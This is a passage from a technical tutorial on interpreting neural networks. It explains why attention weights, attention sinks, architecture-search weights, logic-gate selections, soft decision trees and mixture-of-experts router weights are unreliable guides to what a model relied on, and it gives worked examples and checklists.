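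3. Test the circuits on inputs that distinguish between rules which agree on the training prompts, such as the same-gender names in the replication. Include prompts that the model gets wrong, and report agreement on them separately. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that never made a mistake would agree with the model 99.1% of the time. A circuit can also match more of the errors just by making more mistakes, so the comparison needs a simple baseline. Biasing the output of the hand-found IOI circuit towards the repeated name reproduced only 20% of the model's errors, against the 75% mentioned earlier for restored attention heads, at the same agreement on the prompts the model got right.

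4. Evaluate the circuits with zeros, averages and values from other inputs, keeping only the selected edges. Do this with normalisation both free and frozen at the full model's values. Then restore random subsets of the excluded components, using the same subsets for every circuit. If the ranking of two circuits changes between these conditions, or their difference is within sampling error, report both circuits.

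5. Compare the activations and attention patterns inside the circuit with those in the full model on the same prompts. A change of scale may be harmless, but a lost or reversed distinction is not. If a node in the circuit separates male from female first names, check whether it also does so in the full model. If it doesn't, the explanation of that node applies only to the pruned network.

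## Treating attention weights as a record of what mattered

The last test in that sequence compares attention patterns inside a circuit with those in the full model. An attention weight is a softmax share, a relaxed version of looking up a single position, and it doesn't measure influence. Many people nevertheless read attention patterns on their own, shading each word of an input by the attention weight it received and assuming the answer depended on the darkest words.

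### From weight to contribution

An attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ at every position. Its output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j , \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates in a query. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are what the head moves. A heatmap shows only the weights.

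Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.9 to a position whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a position whose value vector has length 5. Their contributions then have lengths of $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, so the first position contributes less than a fifth as much as the second despite getting nine times the attention.

The first position still affects the output, because its weight reduces the second position's weight. Without the first position, the second would get all the attention and contribute a vector of length 5, ten times as long as before. So a position can matter through what it supplies or through the attention it takes from others, and its weight doesn't distinguish the two.

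In *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed replacing each weight with the length of the weighted value vector. In BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, many heads give large weights to the marker that separates sentences. The marker's value vectors were small, so it contributed much less than its weights suggested. This correction takes little compute, but length ignores direction. Two contributions of equal length that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector has no effect if no later layer responds to its direction.

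A position in a deeper layer can combine information from several words, so the attention weight on it doesn't measure the contribution of the word at that position alone. Suppose the last position gives position 3 a weight of 0.8, and in the layer below, position 3 gave 0.6 to position 1 and 0.4 to itself. A heatmap of the upper layer shows 0.8 for word 3. *Attention rollout* multiplies the weights through the layers and assigns 0.48 to word 1 and 0.32 to word 3. But rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports almost no correlation in BERT between rollout scores and the effect of removing each word (0.08 on one dataset and 0.04 on another).

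Words can also influence where the attention goes. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) traces how a version of GPT-2 with very sparse attention completes "The opposite of 'large' is" with "small". "Large" influenced the answer mostly through five heads that read from its position and wrote to the last position. But features related to "opposite" helped determine the keys at the position of "large". A heatmap of the five heads would highlight "large" and not "opposite", although "small" is the right answer only because of "opposite".

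### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They mainly used BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer averaged these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital notes and answering questions about a text.

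They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output after removing the word. Kendall's $\tau$ measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means the rankings put 70% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The average $\tau$ between attention and gradients was about 0.4 on short film reviews and ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across all the datasets. Between attention and word removal, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44.

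In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of that rise is automatic, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. If a word's vector depends only on that word, its gradient then contains its attention weight as a factor. The word-removal measure, which lets the weights change, also agreed better with attention in the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average. This suggests that much of the poor agreement in BiLSTMs comes from mixing information between words before the attention layer.

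Irrelevant words might also lower $\tau$, since their ranking is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that gradients and word removal generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

Their other two experiments changed the weights of trained models and left the word vectors alone. In one, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per input. The prediction often barely moved, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. In the other, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). For many inputs, the weights they found differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. On one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights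 highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set.

For example, suppose a text has three words, and the final layer would score their vectors individually at 1.95, 2.00 and 2.05. Any set of attention weights then produces a score between 1.95 and 2.05, and so a probability between 0.875 and 0.886. The weights therefore don't explain this prediction. The words may still matter a great deal, because the BiLSTM may have copied information about the decisive word into all three vectors.

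Jain and Wallace's measure of change also made alternative weights easier to find. For a prediction of 0.01, they accepted any probability up to 0.02, or any score below about $-3.9$. The alternative weights could therefore change the score a lot and still pass the test.

The hospital notes were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes are strong evidence of the disease, so the model has to attend to them.

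Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer of trained text classifiers and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but it seldom changed the decision. When they removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by weight. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. The rescaling complicates their test somewhat, since removing one item also changes every other item's contribution. In the example above, removing an item that contributes only 0.09 raises the other contribution from 0.5 to 5.

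Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A trained model computes its attention weights from the input, so weights chosen separately for each input may be ones no trained model would produce. They argued that a fair alternative has to come from a model trained to make the same predictions with different weights across the whole dataset, and they trained such models. They also trained models with equal weights on every word, and on some datasets these did about as well as models with learned attention. Those datasets are little use for studying attention, because the task doesn't require it.

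In their most informative test, they trained a simple classifier that saw each word without its context, using frozen attention weights from another model. The classifier did better with weights from the original BiLSTM than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. Weights from the adversarially trained models were less useful.

Jain and Wallace's experiments show that a heatmap alone doesn't explain a particular prediction, because a very different heatmap is often compatible with the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's frozen-weight test shows that learned weights contain information about which words are useful for a task, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words in any given case. Both results can be true, and Jain and Wallace note that their alternative weights may be unlikely for the model.

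A later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022), measured the information in the weights more directly. It grouped word vectors by attention rank across a test set and estimated how much information each group carried about the model's outputs. In BiLSTMs with additive attention, which scores each vector with a small network, higher-ranked vectors tended to be more informative, but the order of two nearly equal weights was unreliable. These results are averages over a dataset and concern the vectors at each position rather than the words.

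### Passing credit back through softmax

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) tries to account for the whole network by passing the output score back layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs to each step until every word has a share. At an attention layer, the method needs a rule for dividing credit between the weights and the values. One version, AttnLRP, splits the credit equally and passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Another, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and gives all the credit to the values.

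You et al. compared both versions with the effect of removing each word, using BERT on short film-review sentences (SST) and longer film reviews (IMDB). The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Bypassing the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. On SST, the improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers.

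You et al. suggest that the softmax step adds error in two ways. When all the scores are equal, the softmax spreads attention evenly by default, and AttnLRP treats this as evidence that every word contributed. AttnLRP's rule also relies on the slope of the softmax at the current scores, so saturation can distort its results, as it does with attribution patching.

There is also no unique way to divide credit for a product. If we split the credit for $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ in half at each multiplication, computing $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ gives the three numbers credits of 6, 6 and 12, while $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Yet setting any one of the numbers to zero lowers the result by 24. You et al. built two attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

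Despite CP-LRP's advantage, researchers can't ignore the weights, because treating them as constants leaves out words like "opposite", which matter by directing the attention. You et al. also removed words cumulatively, in order of their credit. By this measure, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST (0.83 against 0.79) and CP-LRP did better on IMDB. The evidence so far is that softmax can add error to a credit score, by an amount that depends on the data and the test.

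### Attention sinks

Softmax attention weights always sum to 1, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head looks for a matching name and the ten tokens in view contain none. If all the scores are equal, each token gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant values. If the first token instead has a score of 8 and the others have scores of 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.997. As long as its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

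A token that attracts attention in this way is called an *attention sink*. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but carries little information. In LLaMA and other common language models, the first token can receive the most attention in 98% of heads. Other sinks include punctuation in text and background patches in images.

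Some people remove the first token from a heatmap and rescale the remaining weights, which can create a pattern where there was none. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.997 and two words have weights of 0.002 and 0.001. After rescaling, the words have weights of 0.67 and 0.33, as though the head had clearly selected one over the other.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter language model from scratch to find out what produces sinks. The *sink ratio*, roughly the share of heads that concentrate their attention on a sink, was 46.0% in the standard model. It fell to 13.0% when the training loss covered only positions with at least about 1,000 tokens before them, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mostly help with short-range prediction, because a head can put its attention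 on the first token instead of on distant text that isn't needed.

Doubling the amount of training text raised the sink ratio to 63.3% and lowered perplexity to 9.5, so sinks are not a sign of poor training. Shrinking the heads from 128 coordinates to 8 nearly eliminated sinks but raised perplexity to 11.3.

### Gates and learnable sinks

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a direct way of switching off should make sinks unnecessary. *Gated attention* multiplies a head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, write the gated output as

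$$\tilde o_i = \text{sigmoid}(x_i W_g) \odot o_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the activation at position $i$, $W_g$ is a learned matrix and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. They cite an earlier experiment in which such gates reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%.

Sun and colleagues tested which property of the gate matters. Some of their gates depended on the current activation, which reflects the text so far. Others were fixed after training or depended only on the token's position or identity.

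| Gate | Depends on | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per channel | Current activation | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| One per head | Current activation | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One per token | Current activation | 31.2% | 10.2 |
| One per channel | Nothing (fixed) | 42.2% | 10.1 |
| One per head | Nothing (fixed) | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| One per token | Nothing (fixed) | 44.3% | 10.2 |
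| Position gate | Position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Token gate | Token identity only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

Only gates that depended on the current activation and acted on separate heads or channels nearly eliminated attention sinks. A fixed gate can weaken a head permanently, but it can't switch it off for one sentence and on for the next. A single gate per token can vary with the text, but it affects all heads equally.

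These results support the idea that sinks serve as improvised gates, but they don't quite prove it, because gates also change how a model learns. Kim and colleagues found that gating weakens the gradients through the first token's value during training, so gates might partly prevent sinks from forming instead of making them unnecessary. Either way, the heatmaps of these models would look very different even though the models predict text about equally well.

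In a gated model, a position's contribution is the product of the gate, the attention weight and the value, but a heatmap shows only the weight. With a gate of 0.02, a weight of 0.9 multiplies the value by only 0.018.

Another remedy gives each head a *learnable sink*, an extra score $b$ that takes part in the softmax but has no value attached:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_l e^{s_{il}}} .$$

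The weights on real tokens can now sum to less than 1. With $b = 8$ and ten tokens that all have scores of 0, they sum to 0.003.

In practice this worked only partly. The Chinese company MiniMax tested learnable sinks in a 10-billion-parameter pilot model (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *MiniMax Sparse Attention*). In some heads the new sink absorbed much of the attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. This may be because the first token's score depends on the query, which allows finer control than $b$, which is the same for every query. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and MiniMax left learnable sinks out of its final design.

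### Sparse and hard attention

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, and even a tiny one can matter if its value vector is long, so readers can't strictly rule out any token from a heatmap. Sparse attention is meant to solve this by setting most weights to exactly zero.

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, subtracts a common threshold $t$ from all the scores and replaces negative results with zero:

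$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\; s_j - t) , \qquad \text{with } t \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = 1 .$$

For scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, sparsemax has a threshold of 0.4 and gives weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18. Entmax, a related family of functions, covers the range between softmax and sparsemax. Removing a position with a sparsemax weight of zero leaves that head's output unchanged. But the weights still sum to 1, so at least one position gets weight even when none is relevant.

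In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse attention makes models easier to explain. On three text-classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between each word and the vector at its position, with or without sparse attention. A sparse heatmap looks more decisive, but in these models a short list of attended vectors did not give a short list of influential words. They concluded that sparsity might even make attention less plausible as an explanation.

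MiniMax's attention design makes a hard selection for a different purpose, to reduce the computation needed for very long texts. For each position and each group of 16 heads, a small selector picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and ordinary softmax attention runs only on those blocks, which hold at most 2,048 tokens. Because this selection gives the selector no useful gradient, Lai and colleagues train it to match the attention weights inside the chosen blocks. A 109-billion-parameter model with this design performed about as well as one with full attention on most benchmarks.

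Attention sinks persisted under hard selection. The selector learned to include the first block across layers and heads, although nothing forced it to. In the two layers that Lai and colleagues plotted, every head put a substantial share of its attention on the first token. This is unsurprising, since the weights inside the selected blocks still sum to 1.

Draye and colleagues used a method that does let a head attend to nothing. They start from a pretrained model and give every pair of positions a yes-or-no mask $A_{ij}$, which equals 1 with probability $\text{sigmoid}(q_i \cdot k_j)$. The head's output becomes

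$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Further training minimises the expected number of open links, adjusting automatically to keep the prediction loss near a chosen target. The masks are binary in the forward pass, and Gumbel-softmax with a straight-through estimator provides the gradients.

After this training, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, used 0.44%. For GPT-2, this amounts to fewer than ten links per head over a whole 64-token passage. Performance fell only slightly. GPT-2's target loss was 3.50, compared with 3.48 before, and OLMo's was 2.29, compared with 2.25.

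First-token sinks mostly disappeared as well. In ordinary GPT-2, the first token's share of attention rose after the early layers and stayed high. In the sparse version, attention to the first token was concentrated in the first three layers and close to zero from the sixth on. Since the masked weights don't have to sum to 1, a head can close all its links.

Circuits in the sparse models were smaller too. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by patching them one at a time, then counted how many they needed to recover 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the ordinary model 61. On the main test tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Part of the reduction in links is automatic, because over 99% of the sparse models' links are closed before the search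 begins, so the reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation has become simpler.

However, the sparse model may not do the task the same way as the original. On two tasks, only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions of GPT-2. The strongest links in matching heads overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they aimed to reorganise the model rather than describe the original. The sparse model is easier to inspect, which helps people who will use it, but they can't rely on its heatmaps to explain the original.

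A zero attention weight shows only that one head in one layer moved no information directly from one position to another. The same information may still have travelled through another head or through an intermediate position.

The zero-weighted position may even affect the same head's output. In Draye and colleagues' method, the softmax runs over all positions before the mask closes any links, so a masked position's score still lowers the weights on the others. If two positions both score 1 and the mask closes the second link, the first keeps a weight of 0.5. If the second position's score rises to 5, the first position's weight falls to 0.018, although the second link is still closed. Sparsemax avoids this as long as the excluded position's score stays below the threshold.

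A large attention weight is weaker evidence than a weight of exactly zero. It shows that the query and key matched well compared with the alternatives, but not that the value was large, that later layers used it, or that the value came from the word at that position. This is true even when the other weights are exactly zero.

### Before citing a heatmap

These checks test a claim that a model gave a certain answer because of certain words. The first two need only numbers from a single run of the model, and the others need further runs.

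1. Name the layer, the head and the position that is doing the attending. An average over many heads can hide heads with opposite effects. In later layers, describe the result as attention to a position, not to a word.

2. Multiply each weight by the length of its value vector, and by the gate if the model has one. Leave sinks in the picture and don't rescale the other weights. Don't interpret the order of weights that are nearly equal.

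3. Replace the head's weights with equal ones, then shuffle the original weights among the positions. Measure the change in the score of the answer rather than its probability, which may hardly move when the model is confident. If the score stays about the same, the pattern doesn't explain the answer. When several heads support the claim, change them all together as well, because one may compensate for another.

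4. Set the weight in question to zero, once leaving the other weights alone and once rescaling them to sum to 1. If only the rescaled version changes the answer, the position mattered mainly by taking attention away from others.

5. Replace the highlighted word in the input with a plausible alternative and run the whole model again. Do the same with some words that the heatmap leaves pale, especially words like "opposite" or "not" that change what the model should look for. If two words carry the same information, replace them both at once.

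6. Before using a zero weight to argue that the model ignored a word, replace that word in the input too. If the answer changes, the information reached it by another route.

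## Reading a soft gate as a choice between parts

Some networks use softmax weights to mix their own components, as an attention head does to mix positions. Several candidate components process the same input, and the network multiplies each output by a learned weight and adds the results. People then read the weights as a ranking, and often keep only the component with the largest weight. The weights sum to 1, so one can grow only if others shrink, unlike circuit masks or the gates in gated attention and gated SAEs, which act on each part separately.

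Suppose parts A, B and C have weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and B and C compute nearly the same thing. Choosing the part with the largest weight would pick A, although B and C together have 60% of the weight. If A outputs −1 on some input and B and C both output 1, the mixture outputs 0.2. Replacing the mixture with A alone changes the output by 1.2, while replacing it with B alone changes it by 0.8, so B is the better substitute on that input.

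Removing the parts one at a time gives the same wrong answer. Removing A, B or C changes the output by 0.4, 0.35 or 0.25 respectively, or by 0.8, 0.43 or 0.27 if the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. A has the largest effect either way, because when B is removed, C still supplies part of the same contribution. Removing B and C together reveals the problem, since this changes the output more than removing A does.

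### Choosing operations in architecture search

Neural architecture search automates the design of networks. In DARTS, a method that Liu, Simonyan and Yang published in 2019, each connection in the network (an edge) needs one operation, such as a convolution or a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. During the search, every candidate operation $o$ on an edge runs, and the edge outputs

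$$\bar m(x) = \sum_o \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\, o(x) .$$

DARTS alternates between adjusting the operations' internal weights to reduce the training loss and adjusting the $\alpha_o$ to reduce the validation loss. It then keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha_o$ on each edge.

He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *DiNTS*, a related method for medical scans, point out that an operation with a small weight can still change the output a lot. As with attention weights, the effect also depends on the size of what the weight multiplies. They add that nearly binary weights may not be enough, because if the final network has to obey rules about which edges can go together, the program may have to discard an edge with a large weight.

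Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, compared the weights with a direct measure of each operation's strength. They fixed an edge to one operation, trained the rest of the search network until it converged again, and recorded the network's accuracy. On three randomly chosen edges, the operations ranked differently by weight than by accuracy, and some with small weights were among the strongest. In a search space called S2, where each edge offers only a skip connection or a convolution, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges, but the convolution gave better accuracy on half of them.

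Their explanation is that successive edges all refine an estimate of the same features. An edge's input is already such an estimate, produced by the full mixture on earlier edges, while the convolution's output is only one part of the next estimate. Suppose the input's error has a variance of 1, the convolution's error has a variance of 4, and the errors are independent. The mixture with the smallest error then weights the skip connection 0.8 and the convolution 0.2, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.8. All of that improvement comes from adding the convolution. Keeping only the operation with the largest weight on every edge would leave a network that just copies its input.

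Two observations support this account. Swapping two edges in every block of the trained search network lowered its accuracy only from 88% to 81%, while swapping layers in VGG, an ordinary image network without skip connections, lowered accuracy from 93% to 10%. The skip connections' lead in weight also grew as the search network improved, so training the relaxed network better can make the weights a worse guide.

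Wang and colleagues instead proposed choosing operations by removing them. For each edge in turn, they temporarily delete each operation, keep the one whose absence lowers validation accuracy most, and train the network briefly before moving to the next edge. The table shows the CIFAR-10 test error of the architectures each rule selected. The S4 search space contains a convolution and an operation that outputs random noise. NAS-Bench-201 is a standard collection of architectures with known accuracies.

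| Search space | Largest weight | Removal | Removal, all weights kept equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DARTS | 3.00% | 2.61% | 2.87% |
| S2 | 4.85% | 2.79% | 2.59% |
| S4 | 7.20% | 2.64% | 2.58% |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 45.7% | 11.89% | 6.20% |

Some of the improvement comes from the extra training between decisions. In the DARTS space, combining that training with the largest-weight rule gave an error of 2.85%, so the removal test accounts for the further drop to 2.61%. Most surprisingly, the last column shows that removal selected good architectures even from search networks whose weights on the operations stayed equal throughout training and so contained no information about them.

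As described above, the removal test can understate an operation's importance when a near-duplicate remains. This can't happen within an edge in S2 or S4, where each edge has only two operations and they are very different. The DARTS space includes convolutions of several sizes, which may partly duplicate each other.

### Logic gates and the parts of the gap

Training a logic-gate network involves the same kind of choice for every unit, among 16 gates. An architecture search can recover from a bad rounding step by retraining the final network's weights, but a logic gate has no weights to retrain. In the 12-layer soft networks that Yousefi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, 49.81% of the units still spread their weight across the gates about as evenly as untrained units do. Picking the gate with the largest weight in such a unit is close to arbitrary. Adding Gumbel noise and making a hard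 choice in the forward pass left no units in that state and produced the 98% cut in the discretisation gap mentioned earlier. The gap also grew with depth in the soft networks, but not in the modified ones.

Yousefi and colleagues attribute much of this to the noise, which favours solutions that are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, Kim (2026) tested the noise and the hard choice separately. The table shows the largest gap in accuracy during training, for six-layer networks on black-and-white images of handwritten digits at a temperature of 2.

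| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft mixture | 24% | 40% |
| Hard choice | 0% | 1% |

The hard choice removed the gap, while the noise widened it. A soft unit can blend gates into an output of 0.6, which a hard unit can't produce on binary inputs because it uses a single gate. But the peak gaps overstate the practical problem, because the soft networks' gaps had shrunk to 0.6% and 2.1% by the end of training. Lower temperatures also reduced the gaps.

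Kim divides the discretisation gap into a *selection gap*, which comes from replacing the mixture with one gate, and a *computation gap*, which comes from replacing that gate's smooth formula with Boolean logic. For example, the smooth version of AND multiplies its inputs, so 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.36, but rounding both inputs to 1 first gives 1. With binary inputs the two versions agree, so the computation gap is zero.

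A network with no discretisation gap can still have a much higher loss than the best discrete network. Gerlach divides this excess loss into three terms. In one example, the trained soft network and its rounded version both have a loss of 0.30, while the best possible soft network has a loss of 0.10 and the best discrete network 0.12.

| Gap | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Trained soft loss minus best soft loss | 0.20 |
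| Relaxation | Best soft loss minus best discrete loss | −0.02 |
| Discretisation | Rounded loss minus trained soft loss | 0 |
| Total | Rounded loss minus best discrete loss | 0.18 |

Rounding did no harm here, but selecting by largest weight still produced a poor network. The relaxation gap is never positive, because every discrete network is a special case of a soft network.

Hard forward passes make the selection gap zero by construction, but they don't guarantee an accurate circuit. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) uses them for both a unit's gate and its inputs, so the network in training is already the circuit that will be deployed. Kim's networks with hard choices and no noise had a selection gap of exactly zero at every temperature, yet their accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 50.9% to 58.1% depending on the temperature used for the gradient. Hard choices with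 Gumbel noise did much worse at low temperatures, falling to 18.9%. Kim attributes this to the noise sometimes selecting a poor gate early on, after which a low temperature concentrates the gradient on that gate and reinforces the mistake.

Fixing a unit to one gate isn't necessarily safe, even when the unit strongly favors that gate. Gerlach fixed single units to their highest-weighted gate and measured the change in loss. How undecided a unit had been only weakly predicted this change, with rank correlations between 0.02 and 0.45 depending on the layer and architecture. A gradient estimate of the change did much better, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.99. But choosing the gate with the best gradient estimate failed, often because that gate changed the unit's output by a large amount. Gradient estimates are unreliable for large changes, a limitation that attribution patching shares.

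### Soft decision trees

A decision tree sends each input down one branch at every split until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. People can read the path as a rule. A soft tree sends the input down both branches, with a probability for each, and averages the leaves' predictions. *Hardening* the tree means keeping only the most probable path.

Reading a soft gate as a hard choice can cause less error in classification than in regression. Suppose an input reaches one leaf with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If the leaves give the class "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the soft tree outputs 0.82 and the hard tree 0.9, so both predict "yes". If the leaves instead predict prices of 10 and 20, the soft tree predicts 14 and the hard tree 10.

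In *From Soft Trees to Hard Trees*, Zeng, Yao and colleagues (2022) study why hardening often fails for regression, citing earlier work where it succeeded for classification. They trained a small soft tree to fit a step function with four levels, which a hard tree of the same size can represent exactly. The soft tree's loss mostly fell during training, but the hardened tree's loss rose at around 20,000 iterations and dropped sharply at around 30,000. Picking the soft tree with the lowest loss therefore doesn't guarantee the best hard tree. In another test, soft trees trained on different samples of the data made similar predictions, but their hardened versions differed a lot. Someone reading rules from one of those hard trees could easily mistake a quirk of the sample for a pattern in the data.

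Making the splits steeper during training made the two kinds of tree more similar but also made the loss harder to minimise. These were toy problems with one input variable, so they show how hardening can fail but not how often.

### Router weights in mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models replace a transformer's feed-forward block with dozens of smaller networks, called *experts*. For each token, a *router* scores the experts, and only the $k$ with the highest scores run. The layer outputs

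$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i \, E_i(x) ,$$

where $E_i(x)$ is an expert's output and $g_i$ is its softmax weight. The selection is therefore hard, but the weights are soft. Researchers often use these weights, or the frequency with which the router selects an expert, to decide which experts matter and which they can delete to save memory.

A router's weights help predict how much each expert changes the layer's output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, calculated exactly how much deleting each expert changes the output, including the effect of the replacement that the router then selects. They compared this with a simple score, the router weight times the length of the expert's output, summed over tokens. In four models, the two measures usually agreed on about 95% of the experts to delete, and on roughly 85% in the worst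 case. The weight alone isn't enough, because the experts' outputs differ in length.

Predicting the effect on the model's answer is harder. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they ranked the active experts by some measure, then compared how the model's loss changed when they removed the top-ranked expert and when they removed the bottom-ranked one. They tried four measures averaged over a body of text, including how often the router selected the expert and its average weight when selected. None of the 60 combinations of measure and layer reliably predicted which removal would raise the loss more, and the average difference was always below 0.23 standard deviations.

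The router's weight on the specific token did slightly better, passing the test in one of 15 layers, the last layer of OLMoE, with a difference of 0.231 standard deviations. The other results probably aren't pure noise, since 13 of the 15 differences were in the expected direction. So the weight seems to carry a little information about an expert's importance, but far too little to rank the experts for a particular token.

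Redundancy explains much of this. Engmann and colleagues tested five of the first ten layers of OLMoE, which has 16. In those five, removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats on average. A nat is a unit of log probability, and a rise of 0.083 nats lowers the probability of the right token by about 8%. In the last layer, the average rise was 0.431 nats, but this average is misleading too, because the median was below 0.02 nats while one token in twenty had a rise of more than 2.6 nats, which cuts the right token's probability by over 90%.

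Removing a single expert can greatly change a model's output. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that removing one top-weighted expert lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. Without a comparison with lower-weighted experts, this doesn't show that the weight predicted the effect. *Awakening Dormant Experts* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which experts get low router scores on some inputs even though removal tests on other difficult tokens show that they are critical.

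It would be wrong to conclude that routing doesn't matter. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) changed the routing of a model with eight active experts and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Change to the routing | Increase in perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Same experts, router weights discarded | 49.7% |
| Experts drawn at random using the router's probabilities | 310% |
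| Experts drawn uniformly at random | 1,667% |

The choice of experts matters more than their exact weights, although the weights matter too. A 49.7% increase in perplexity is about 0.40 nats per token, several times the average rise from removing seven of eight experts in an early layer of OLMoE. Both the models and the interventions differ, however. Engmann and colleagues changed one layer at one position, and the rest of the network can often compensate for such a change.

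Even the hard selection doesn't reliably identify the best experts. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) used correct solutions to mathematics problems to compare the router's choice with 32 other sets of experts of the same size. They scored each set by the probability the model gave to the solution's next token when using that set. The table shows results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with tokens grouped by their average probability under the alternative sets.

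| Average probability under the alternatives | Router's choice was best | Probability with router's choice | Probability with best set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 90% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50–90% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The differences in the last two columns overstate the router's failings, because the best of 33 sets, picked with knowledge of the right token, will usually beat any choice made in advance. The ranking of the router's choice among those sets is better evidence. On the hardest tokens, its choice was among the ten best sets 36.7% of the time, compared with 30.3% by chance, so it was little better there than a typical alternative.

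Yoon and colleagues trace this to training. An expert that isn't selected for a token gets no gradient from it, like a latent that TopK drops, so training gives no signal about whether that expert would have done better. Retraining only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, shifted two models' success rates on competition mathematics. Part of the problem is therefore in the routing rather than in the experts' abilities.

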